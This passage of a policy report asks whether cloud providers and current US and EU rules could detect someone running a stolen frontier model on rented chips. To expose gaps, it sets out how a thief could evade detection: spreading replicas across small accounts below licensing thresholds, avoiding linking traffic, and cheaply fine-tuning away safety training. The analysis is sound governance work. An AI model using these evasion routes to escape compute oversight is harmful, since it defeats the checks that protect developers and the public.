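The thief could avoid these links by renting all 288 chips through one account, which would still be far below a threshold meant for frontier training. But an order for 36 nodes is more likely to involve a salesperson and a contract, and the whole service would depend on one identity. A provider that discovered the deception could shut down every replica at once.

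## What do the rules tell providers to look for, and would they catch a stolen model?

No rule in force in December 2026 requires a cloud provider to look for a stolen model. Between 2023 and 2025, US officials and legislators wrote their rules mainly for customers who train large models. In 2026 the federal government shifted its focus to where a customer is based and how many chips it uses, criteria that also cover inference. But the thief in the reference case rents 288 chips, which is below the new threshold of about 758 chips of the H100 or H200 class.

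### Rules about training

Five measures made training the event to watch for, at least in part:

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | A foreign customer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The provider reports the customer, under rules the Department of Commerce was to write | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
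| Commerce's proposed cloud rule (January 2024) | Any foreign customer (identity check); a foreign customer training a large model useful for cyberattacks (report) | The provider verifies the customer and reports the training within 15 days | Still a proposal, and the training report has lost its legal basis |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | A customer rents enough computing power to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The provider checks identity and purpose, keeps records and can shut the customer down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
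| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | A foreign customer trains a model whose weights need an export license | The provider treats the training as a warning sign | Commerce never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Commerce guidance (May 2025) | Chips train models for certain military purposes on behalf of a company from China or another arms-embargoed country | The exporter or provider may need a license | The November 2026 rule covers much of the same ground |

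Executive Order 14110 included an interim definition for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a single connected cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs 1,979 × 10¹² operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a cluster that fast needs about 50,000 H100s. The interim definition might therefore have missed even the 32,500-chip training run in the earlier example. The 288 chips in the reference case would have to train for about 28 years at 40% utilization to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

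The order did address theft by requiring developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. That duty did not extend to the cloud providers whose chips a thief might rent.

The proposed cloud rule combined identity checks from the 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity with a training report from Biden's order. US providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least 25% of it or substantially controlled it. They would also have had to record payment details and internet addresses.

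The identity checks would have been much more useful for catching the stolen model than the training report, which would not have applied to any of the twelve accounts. The checks had no minimum size, so a foreign thief would have had to pass one for each account, and the providers would have held the records that can link the accounts. A thief posing as an American company would have had an easier time, because providers only had to establish that such a customer was not foreign.

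When Trump revoked Biden's order, he left the 2021 order in place. Commerce could therefore still adopt the identity checks, but it does not appear to have done so.

SB 1047 would have applied to some inference customers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check any customer renting enough computing power to train a very large model, whether or not the customer trained one. A company serving a popular model on tens of thousands of chips might therefore have been checked, but a customer renting 288 chips would not have been. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or operate models.

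Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. California's later law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but does not require cloud providers to screen customers.

### When the weights themselves needed a license

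Only the AI Diffusion Rule applied to the stolen file itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added model weights to the goods and technologies that may need a US export license. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that the new category, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the weights private.

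Even this category might not have included the model in the reference case. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training a model that uses all 700 billion of its weights for every token reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens. Training one that uses only 37 billion, as DeepSeek-V3 does, reaches it after about 450 trillion, some 30 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used. A thief could steal a very capable model whose training used too little computation for the rule to cover it.

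The rule added a red flag for cloud providers, a warning sign that exporters may not ignore. If a foreign customer used rented chips to train a model in the new category, the provider was to expect the customer to take the finished weights abroad. The flag did not cover a customer who brought a model that was already trained.

Training also appeared in one of the rule's exceptions, which let exporters send chips to certain manufacturers without applying for a license. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters could not use the exception if the chips would be used to train an AI model or for anything else unrelated to making or storing such products. The exception therefore also excluded chips meant for running a model, though it mentioned only training.

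The weights category could have helped after a theft was discovered. US export law forbids anyone to store, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. If a developer could have proved that its weights were on a foreign provider's machines, the provider would have had a clear legal reason to stop serving them. The November 2026 rule abolished the category, so exporting these weights no longer requires a license of its own. Stealing trade secrets is still a crime, and a court can still order a provider to act.

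The May 2025 guidance, which Commerce issued when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, applied much more narrowly. Exporters and foreign cloud companies might need a license if they knew that chips would train models for a company from an arms-embargoed country and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Commerce's press release mentioned both training and inference, but the policy statement dealt with training. The thief in the example does not train anything, and the provider is unlikely to know of any military purpose.

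### Screening as a condition of selling chips to China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its limits on chip sales and made customer screening one of the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Bureau would refuse licenses to sell chips such as the H200 to China and Macau. The Bureau now reviews each application individually.

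The new policy covers chips below two limits, one for calculation and one for memory. The first uses total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832, below the limit of 21,000. It can read 4,800 gigabytes per second from memory, below the limit of 6,500. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

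Buyers must have procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

If the thief rented H200s from a Chinese data center that had bought them on these terms, the data center would have to decide whether the thief was an authorized user. That depends on who the thief appears to be, not on which model they run.

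### A limit on renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to January 2009, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, a position the bureau confirmed in 2014. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a US agency was mapping such rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exposed the loophole.

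The House of Representatives had already voted to change this in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's remote use of a chip much as it controls the chip's export. Providers would have no new duties until Commerce wrote rules under it. The bill was not yet law in early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending legislation.

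Commerce acted without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley reads it more narrowly: the bureau has limited its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it. The license requirement applies to the chips, not to the customer's connection to them. It works as follows:

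1. A company exporting advanced chips to a data center needs a license if it knows that the data center will give a company from one of the listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP.
2. If the data center takes on such a customer later, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the party responsible, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs a license.
3. A data center that already served such customers before November 19 has until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

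In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company cannot claim to lack knowledge if it deliberately avoided the facts. To comply, data centers and exporters must investigate their customers and any direct or indirect owners those customers have in the listed countries.

Because the rule covers providers based on the chips they hold, it applies to many more of them than the 2024 proposal, which would have covered US companies and their foreign resellers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

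The rule applies the same license requirement to training and running advanced models. Its summary says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train these models, but the background section refers to computing power for "training or running" them.

The new rule appears to be limited to data centers outside the United States. A chip that stays in the country is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country, so it doesn't trigger the license requirement. If the thief rented all 36 nodes in the United States, the rule would probably not apply, whatever the thief's nationality. The Remote Access Security Act could cover this case because it would apply to remote use.

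### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so the threshold is the same for both:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is 95 nodes of eight chips. For several of the deployments discussed so far, the total is:

| Deployment | Chips | Million TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the thief's twelve accounts | 24 H200s | 0.38 | 3% |
| The whole reference case | 288 H200s | 4.6 | 38% |
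| DeepSeek's public service, February 2025 | About 1,800 H800s | 28 | 2.4 times |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 H100s | 515 | 43 times |
| A million agents with short prompts | 460,000 H200s | 7,300 | 600 times |

The rule therefore covers large-scale inference. If a Chinese company rented enough chips in a foreign data center to run a service like DeepSeek's, the data center would need a license. It would also need one if the company used the chips to run a large automated workforce, even if the company never trained a model on them.

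A customer can run a substantial service while staying below the threshold. At the lowest rate SemiAnalysis measured, 94 nodes of H200s would generate about 7 billion output tokens a day. They could run about 1,600 agents around the clock with 8,000-token prompts. The rule would not apply until the reference case grew to more than two and a half times its size, even if one openly Chinese-owned company rented every chip in a single foreign data center.

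The threshold is stricter than an earlier limit on chip shipments, which did not cover rentals. The Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without applying for a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s.

TPP measures only calculation speed, so it understates the value of chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is faster than an H100 at inference. The H20 has a TPP of only 2,368, so it would take more than 5,000 of them to reach the threshold. The H20 probably does not count toward the total at all, because Nvidia designed it to stay below the limits of the chip categories the rule covers. The bureau's January policy on sales to China also limited memory bandwidth, but its November threshold uses TPP alone.

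### What counts as one data center

The rule also adds up the chips in "linked data centers" to keep companies from avoiding the threshold by using several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network so that they work as a unit.

This definition fits training better than inference because replicas of a finished model, unlike sites that share a training run, don't need to communicate with each other. If the thief rented nodes from four unrelated providers and sent each user's request to whichever replica was free, the providers would still be running four separate facilities. Commerce might argue that the customer's load balancer links the facilities by spreading work among them, but the definition seems to concern how the operators run their data centers.

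Law firms' descriptions of the rule also differ on whose computing power counts toward the total. Wiley refers to computing power that a data center provides to "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies." Suppose a data center in Finland already rents 700 H200s to several Chinese companies, and the thief, also openly Chinese-owned, rents nine nodes there with 72 more. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, the thief is far below it. If it applies to all such customers together, the total is 12.2 million TPP and the data center needs a license. The data center would then have a reason to check every Chinese customer more carefully, including the thief, but nothing would show which of them had stolen a model.

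### Where the customer is based

The rule covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Group D:5), such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The rule would not cover a criminal organization based in Europe, however many chips it rented, or a dishonest employee of an American AI company who sold its weights to a customer outside the group of countries it covers. It treats where a customer is based as a sign of risk, which is reasonable for a measure meant to limit the computing power available to rival states, but someone who steals a model may be based anywhere.

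For a customer who hides its owners, the legal duty and the practical result differ:

| Customer running the stolen model in one foreign data center | Does the data center need a license? | What would screening find? |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to a listed country, 288 chips | No | Probably an ordinary company |
| Openly Chinese-owned, 288 chips | No | The owner, but not the theft |
| Openly Chinese-owned, 1,000 chips | Yes | The owner, but not the theft |
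| Secretly Chinese-owned, 1,000 chips | Yes, once the data center knows or should know | Possibly the owner, if the check goes deep enough |

In the third case, Commerce would also learn about the customer, because the data center would have to apply for a license. The government might know of a theft that the data center had not heard about and recognize the customer's name. This is the most plausible way the rule could expose a stolen model, but it works only if the customer is large and open about its ownership.

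A thief backed by the Chinese government may not need a foreign cloud. Nanos and his coauthors say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The reference case needs about 0.4 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment, which is less than 1/3,000 of that total.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

The rule depends on quantity and nationality, with one exemption based on the type of work. Data centers do not need a license for "commercial recommender systems," which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

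Only the exemption in the rule gives providers a reason to check workloads. If a Chinese social media company rents 2,000 chips for recommendations, the data center has to be confident that the company is not running a language model on them instead. A classifier that only separates training from inference would not distinguish a recommendation system already in service from a chatbot, because both are inference.

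The thief doesn't need the exemption because 288 chips are below the threshold. Claiming it would be risky for a larger operation, since the company would have to look like a plausible online shop or social network.

### Objections to the November rule

Industry's clearest objection is the cost. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that was delayed or canceled after the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure covers little more than two weeks, and some of the delayed business may go ahead if Commerce grants licenses.

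Cloud companies also face uncertainty about what counts under the rules. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how data centers are added up as key subjects for public comment. It advises operators with several sites to consider setting apart the computing power they rent to customers from the listed countries. The firm also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier data center deployments contestable, which matters to companies that had relied on the bureau's position since 2009.

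Others question how the rule came about. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules.

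The bureau's main reply is that the new control is "a logical extension" of the existing ones. A company based in China already needs a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, so it should not be able to get the same computing power more easily by renting it. The threshold and the exemption for recommendation systems also keep many customers outside the control.

That is a good argument for limiting large rentals, but it does not make the rule effective against small ones. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI developers may now train their models at home and run inference overseas. If so, they would be moving abroad the work that is easiest to split into rentals below the threshold. Commerce could lower the threshold, but it would have to require licenses for rentals of three nodes to cover even one of the thief's accounts on its own.

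The rule's other main restriction now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that they will be diverted. According to Stan, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The restriction may reduce the number of chips available from unfamiliar providers in those countries, but it does not require providers that have the chips to find out which models their customers run.

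### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also uses a training threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The company that puts the model on the market must then assess its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act calls this company the "provider," a term that doesn't cover a company that only rents out chips.

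The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that follow it send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

In the reference case, the AI Office could therefore learn of the theft within a week of its discovery, but the companies renting out the 36 nodes would have no duty under the Act to search for the stolen copy.

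## Is the difference between training and inference shrinking?

The training thresholds in these rules assume that developers train a large model in one place, on chips that work in lockstep. This is becoming less true, because much of today's training consists of generating text, which is inference, and researchers have trained models on groups of chips far apart. Running a model on a huge scale also takes as many chips as training one. Training and inference are therefore becoming more alike, but mostly at a scale far above the thief's 288 chips.

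### Training that is mostly inference

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text. Developers then improve it in post-training, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a typical round:

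1. The developer's software sends a batch of tasks, such as math problems, to machines running the current model.
2. The model generates several answers to each task.
3. A checking program or another model scores the answers.
4. The software compares each answer's score with the others for the same task.
5. Training machines adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely, then send the new weights to the machines that generate answers.

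One common method makes the comparison in step 4 with this formula, leaving out a small constant:

advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the other six score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same score, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from those answers.

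Step 2 is inference, and developers run it with the same software they use to serve customers. *SortedRL* (2026), which proposes a way to schedule this work, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also give figures for its share:

| Source | Setting | Share spent generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier measurements collected by Gholipour and colleagues | Training that waits for all answers | About 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time |
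| Gholipour and colleagues' own tests | Ordinary answers; long reasoning | 49%; 58% of the time |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% of computing resources |
| Epoch AI | INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run over the internet | About 80% of computing |

Generation's share is high because reading from memory slows it down, not because it takes much arithmetic. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every answer.

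Generating answers and updating weights are also easy to separate. According to *ReFlow* (2026), recent systems run the two tasks at the same time on separate machines. Epoch AI reports that the answers often come from a version of the model two to five updates old, which gives the new weights time to arrive. INTELLECT-2 collected answers from more than 800 nodes. A perfect classifier would label those nodes "inference", even though they were helping to train a model.

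This would hide only part of a frontier run. Suppose the developer in the earlier example spent half of the 70 million chip-hours on reinforcement learning, and 80% of that half on generating answers. About 28 million chip-hours would look like inference. The other 42 million would still occupy about 19,500 chips for 90 days.

Machines that generate answers for training also differ from those in a commercial service because they keep receiving new weights. *SortedRL* cites a model with 32 billion weights that typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate one round of answers. If a 700-gigabyte model were also updated every 20 minutes, each replica would receive about 580 megabytes per second on average. In the reference case, the users' text is about 0.03 megabytes per second per node, and the weights arrive only once. Developers could update less often or send only compressed changes, but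 the generating machines would still need some form of every update they used.

### Training over slow connections

If chips exchanged gradients at every step over typical home internet connections, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years, Epoch AI calculates.

Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and trains it separately for H steps. The groups then compare how far their weights have moved:

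shared update = average over all groups of (weights at the last exchange − the group's weights after H steps)

They apply this update to the shared model and start again. With H = 500, they communicate 500 times less often. Developers can also round the numbers more coarsely and send only the largest changes, saving the rest for a later exchange.

These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting its training computation by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 groups suggests that developers would need six times as much computation as in a single cluster, though nobody has tested the method at that size.

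*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of such methods: large companies can train across several of their own sites, and communities can pool computers over the internet. These two uses have very different consequences for screening.

Large companies would spread a run over a few sites, each still enormous. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with 1,500 chips in each, at over 96% of single-site speed. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

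*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper on Google's method, explains that each separate group is a smaller version of a conventional training cluster, with chips that still exchange gradients at every step. If a developer divided the 32,500 chips in the earlier example among eight sites, each site would have about 4,000, more than five times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Each site would draw over 800 megawatts, about 18 times as much as the entire run in the earlier example.

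Community projects use much smaller units. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run at the time, measured by computation. Up to 20 participants contributed in each round, typically with a single node of eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The model has 72 billion weights and performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster and released in 2023.

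An uncompressed update to 72 billion weights, at four bytes each, would be 288 gigabytes. The participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so each sent about 2 gigabytes per round. Each also downloaded the others' updates, which brought its traffic to roughly 40 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of about 30 megabytes per second. That is about 1,000 times the traffic of one node in the reference case, which carries only users' text, but it is unremarkable for a cloud customer.

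Training Covenant-72B needed about 160 chips at a time, fewer than the thief has. But at 6 FLOP per weight per token, training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took only about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, roughly 1,000 times as much. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the training compute of a 2026 frontier model at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would widen the gap.

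Later projects have trained larger models over the internet, but not necessarily with more computation. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes training a model with 100 billion weights on 48 A100 chips in five US data centers. The project split the model into 16 parts, one per chip, and ran three copies, instead of giving each participant a full copy. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would on chips in one data center. The project stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run tested the method but didn't produce a finished model.

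Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, training over the internet would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade. It bases this doubt partly on Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the computation for the run in the example.

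### Linking the parts of one training job

If developers can divide a training run, providers have to recognize parts that belong together. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to do this. They make five assumptions:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training | Plausible for the largest runs, but many more can host smaller parts |
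| Providers can measure computation, traffic, energy use and, in some cases, activity inside the node | Largely true today |
| Providers can identify their customers | They collect the data, but customers can fake some of it |
| Providers may share reports on large jobs with one another or a regulator | Only partly in place |
| A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months | Well above the usual 100 days or so |

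Under their last assumption, Seferis and Fist set the realistic goal of slowing secret training rather than making it impossible. They consider it enough to stretch a run to three years or more, because other developers would have moved on by then.

Their method first sorts individual jobs. If the customer declares a job to be training, it counts as training. Otherwise, the provider compares the job with limits for total computation, computation per second and bandwidth between nodes. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ per job, so that providers also notice parts of a larger run.

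The second procedure looks for connections between a customer's jobs that might be training:

- If jobs run one after another, it adds up their computation and works out the average rate. A developer might be passing a partly trained model from one job to the next.
- If jobs run at the same time, it checks how much data they exchange. It adds up the computation of jobs that exchange more than a set amount, because they might be training one model together.
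- It then repeats the calculation for combinations of both kinds.

If a total or rate exceeds the limit, an inspector investigates further. The procedure could also cover jobs at several companies if those companies share records and can recognize the same customer under different accounts. Identifying the customer is particularly important for jobs that run one after another, since these don't need to exchange data continuously.

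Seferis and Fist support the method with arguments rather than an experiment. They reason that a customer can add misleading activity to a training job but can't remove the computation it needs, and that dividing a run into successive jobs doesn't reduce the computation per second. If the jobs run at the same time, they argue, even a 1,000-fold reduction in communication would leave a frontier run with a lot of traffic at regular intervals.

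The size of frontier models supports this. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 weight updates. Sending one full set of gradients per update, at four bytes for each of the model's 671 billion weights, adds up to about 630,000 terabytes, and even a thousandth of that is 630 terabytes.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method depends on each provider's ability to recognize training on its own chips. Their classifier could help with small jobs that stay below all three limits. But many honest customers run small training jobs, so a provider would still need evidence that certain jobs belonged together.

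Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a run needed almost no communication, and that small parts would make detection harder still. Developers could, for example, train different experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but nobody has shown that it works at the frontier. The decentralized experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss used only four servers. A larger group has since trained a much bigger model, Covenant-72B, though with less than 1% of the computation in the 10²⁶ FLOP example.

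### Why the method does not link replicas

In the reference case, the method would exclude the thief's accounts before looking for connections. Even at peak speed, 24 H200s perform only about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, less than a fifth of the suggested limit per job. For computation per second, Seferis and Fist propose a limit so low that a customer below it would need more than three or four years to train a frontier model. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that limit is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H200s. The thief's replicas also exchange no data between nodes, so they would not reach the bandwidth limit.

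Lower limits would not solve the problem. The method links simultaneous jobs by the updates they exchange. Independent replicas exchange no updates, so a provider that searched for traffic between the twelve accounts might find none.

Linking the accounts in another way, such as through a shared payment card, would not help the method either, because it is meant to detect small jobs that add up to a big one, and the thief's jobs do not.

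### When inference needs a large cluster

A thief who wanted more than a modest service would lose much of this advantage. At the rates calculated earlier, fleets of agents that work around the clock need the following numbers of H200s:

| Agents | Chips with 8,000-token prompts | Chips with 25,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 630 | 288 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 46,000 | 150,000 |

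With the shorter prompts, 10,000 agents need about six times as many chips as the November 2026 threshold, and about 71,000 agents need as many as the 10²⁶ FLOP training run. At $1.22 per chip-hour, the 4,600 chips would cost about $49 million a year. The provider, its bank and possibly its investors would want to know where that money came from.

The thief could divide the fleet among accounts, because the replicas would still be independent. But at 24 chips per account, 4,600 chips would require 192 accounts. If each had a 5% chance of failing an identity check, as in the earlier example, at least one would almost certainly fail. The thief would also compete with honest companies for thousands of scarce chips.

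Large fleets also give the thief a stronger reason to rent larger blocks of connected machines. If small, separate replicas produced only a fifth as much per chip as those blocks would, the worst case considered earlier, the thief would need 23,000 chips instead of 4,600. The thief may be able to afford that inefficiency on a few dozen nodes, but on a large fleet it could add hundreds of millions of dollars over a few years.

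The most capable models may require such blocks anyway. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* speculates that Anthropic's Mythos might have about 10 trillion weights, and that its size was chosen to suit large groups of Google chips. At one byte per weight, a model of that size would need at least nine connected H200 nodes (72 chips) or one GB200 rack. Either order would include less than 1/400 of the chips in the training example.

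Large inference customers are easier to notice, but their size does not show that they are running a stolen model. A provider could review each of them, as it could large training customers, and ask which model the customer runs and where the model came from.

### Fine-tuning a stolen model

A thief might want to change the model before using it, for example to remove its safety training or improve its performance on a particular task. Seferis and Fist cite research showing that removing safety training from an openly available model can be easy and cheap. They treat this as outside their method's scope because the job is far too small.

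Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in pretraining. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens, 1.3% of the number used in pretraining. Suppose the stolen 700-billion-weight model uses 37 billion weights for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. At 40% utilization, fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens would take about 2,300 chip-hours, or eight hours on all 288 chips. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take one node about two hours. Both estimates are probably too low, but even ten times the larger one would be insignificant next to 70 million chip-hours.

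The job's memory needs can make it more conspicuous than its computation. To adjust every weight in the usual way, the chips have to store the weights, their gradients and other values used in training. The *ZeRO* paper puts the total at 16 bytes per weight, or 11.2 terabytes for the stolen model. That requires at least ten connected H200 nodes, while each of the thief's accounts has three.

Other methods need much less extra memory. LoRA, a common one, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Rahman and Tajdari included 42 LoRA runs in the tests of their classifier. A provider that ran the classifier on every node could therefore probably notice an undisguised two-hour job, while one that only counted computation would miss it.

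A thief has to adjust the stolen weights only once, because the thief can then copy them to every replica. At most, the provider would see a short training job in one account that otherwise ran inference, and noticing that job would not reveal the theft. If the customer had declared that it would never train a model, the provider would have a reason to ask questions.

Reinforcement learning on the stolen model would be harder to recognize, since most of the chips would be generating answers. But unlike in the original service, the replicas would depend on a shared training job and keep receiving new weights, so continued training would create some of the traffic that Seferis and Fist look for.

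### Dependence and scale

The difference most likely to last is that chips in a training run depend on one another. Low-communication training lets them exchange updates less often and send less data, and reinforcement learning confines the heaviest exchange to fewer machines. Both still require the parts to exchange some information, unless developers find a way to train them independently and combine them only at the end.

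When a finished model answers requests, only the chips running the same copy of it depend on one another. A thief can therefore expand a service by adding copies, without linking them the way the parts of a training run are linked.

The difference in size is much less permanent. For example, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that Stanford's Marin project was training a model not much smaller than the stolen one, with pretraining due to finish on December 1. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run used 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and was expected to take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 792 chips, less than three times as many as the thief rents, though they are newer and faster.

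The computation needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut it by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match the result of the 32,500-chip run with about 1,200 chips of the same type. Providers could still easily notice frontier runs if those kept growing, but they would find it harder to detect someone training a model as capable as today's best.

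## What would make a stolen model easier to find?

A provider can't find the twelve accounts in the example by their size or the traffic between them. To find them, it would have to learn more about its customers, hear from the developer that a model has been stolen, or recognize the model by its answers. There are proposals for all three, and most would also burden honest customers.

### Checking smaller customers

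The simplest proposal is to lower the threshold for a full identity check. The November 2026 rule applies from about 758 H200s, and each of the thief's accounts has 24. Nobody appears to have published how many customers a lower threshold would add, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a provider has 500 customers with at least 758 chips, and halving the size doubles the number of customers, as is roughly true of company sizes in general:

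customers to review = 500 × 758 ÷ threshold in chips

If each review takes an analyst five working days, the provider needs this many people:

| Threshold | Customers to review | Full-time analysts | Effect on the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 chips | 500 | 11 | None |
| 288 chips | 1,300 | 30 | None, unless the provider knows the accounts belong together |
| 24 chips | 16,000 | 360 | The provider reviews every account |
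| 8 chips | 47,000 | 1,080 | The same, even if the thief rents single nodes |

The provider could afford a $5,000 review for customers who stay. An account with 24 chips pays $63,000 to $106,000 over 90 days, so the review would take 5 to 8% of the revenue. A customer who rents one node for four hours pays only $40 to $65. A sensible threshold for review would therefore count rental time as well as chips, so that it would cover a permanent service but not a student testing a program for an afternoon.

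In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) expects providers to do most of the work, because the US export-control agency already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware. The extra cost might lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead, although China currently has few to export. Even after this work, the provider would have only twelve sets of company documents, with no mention of a stolen model in any of them.

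### Finding the owners

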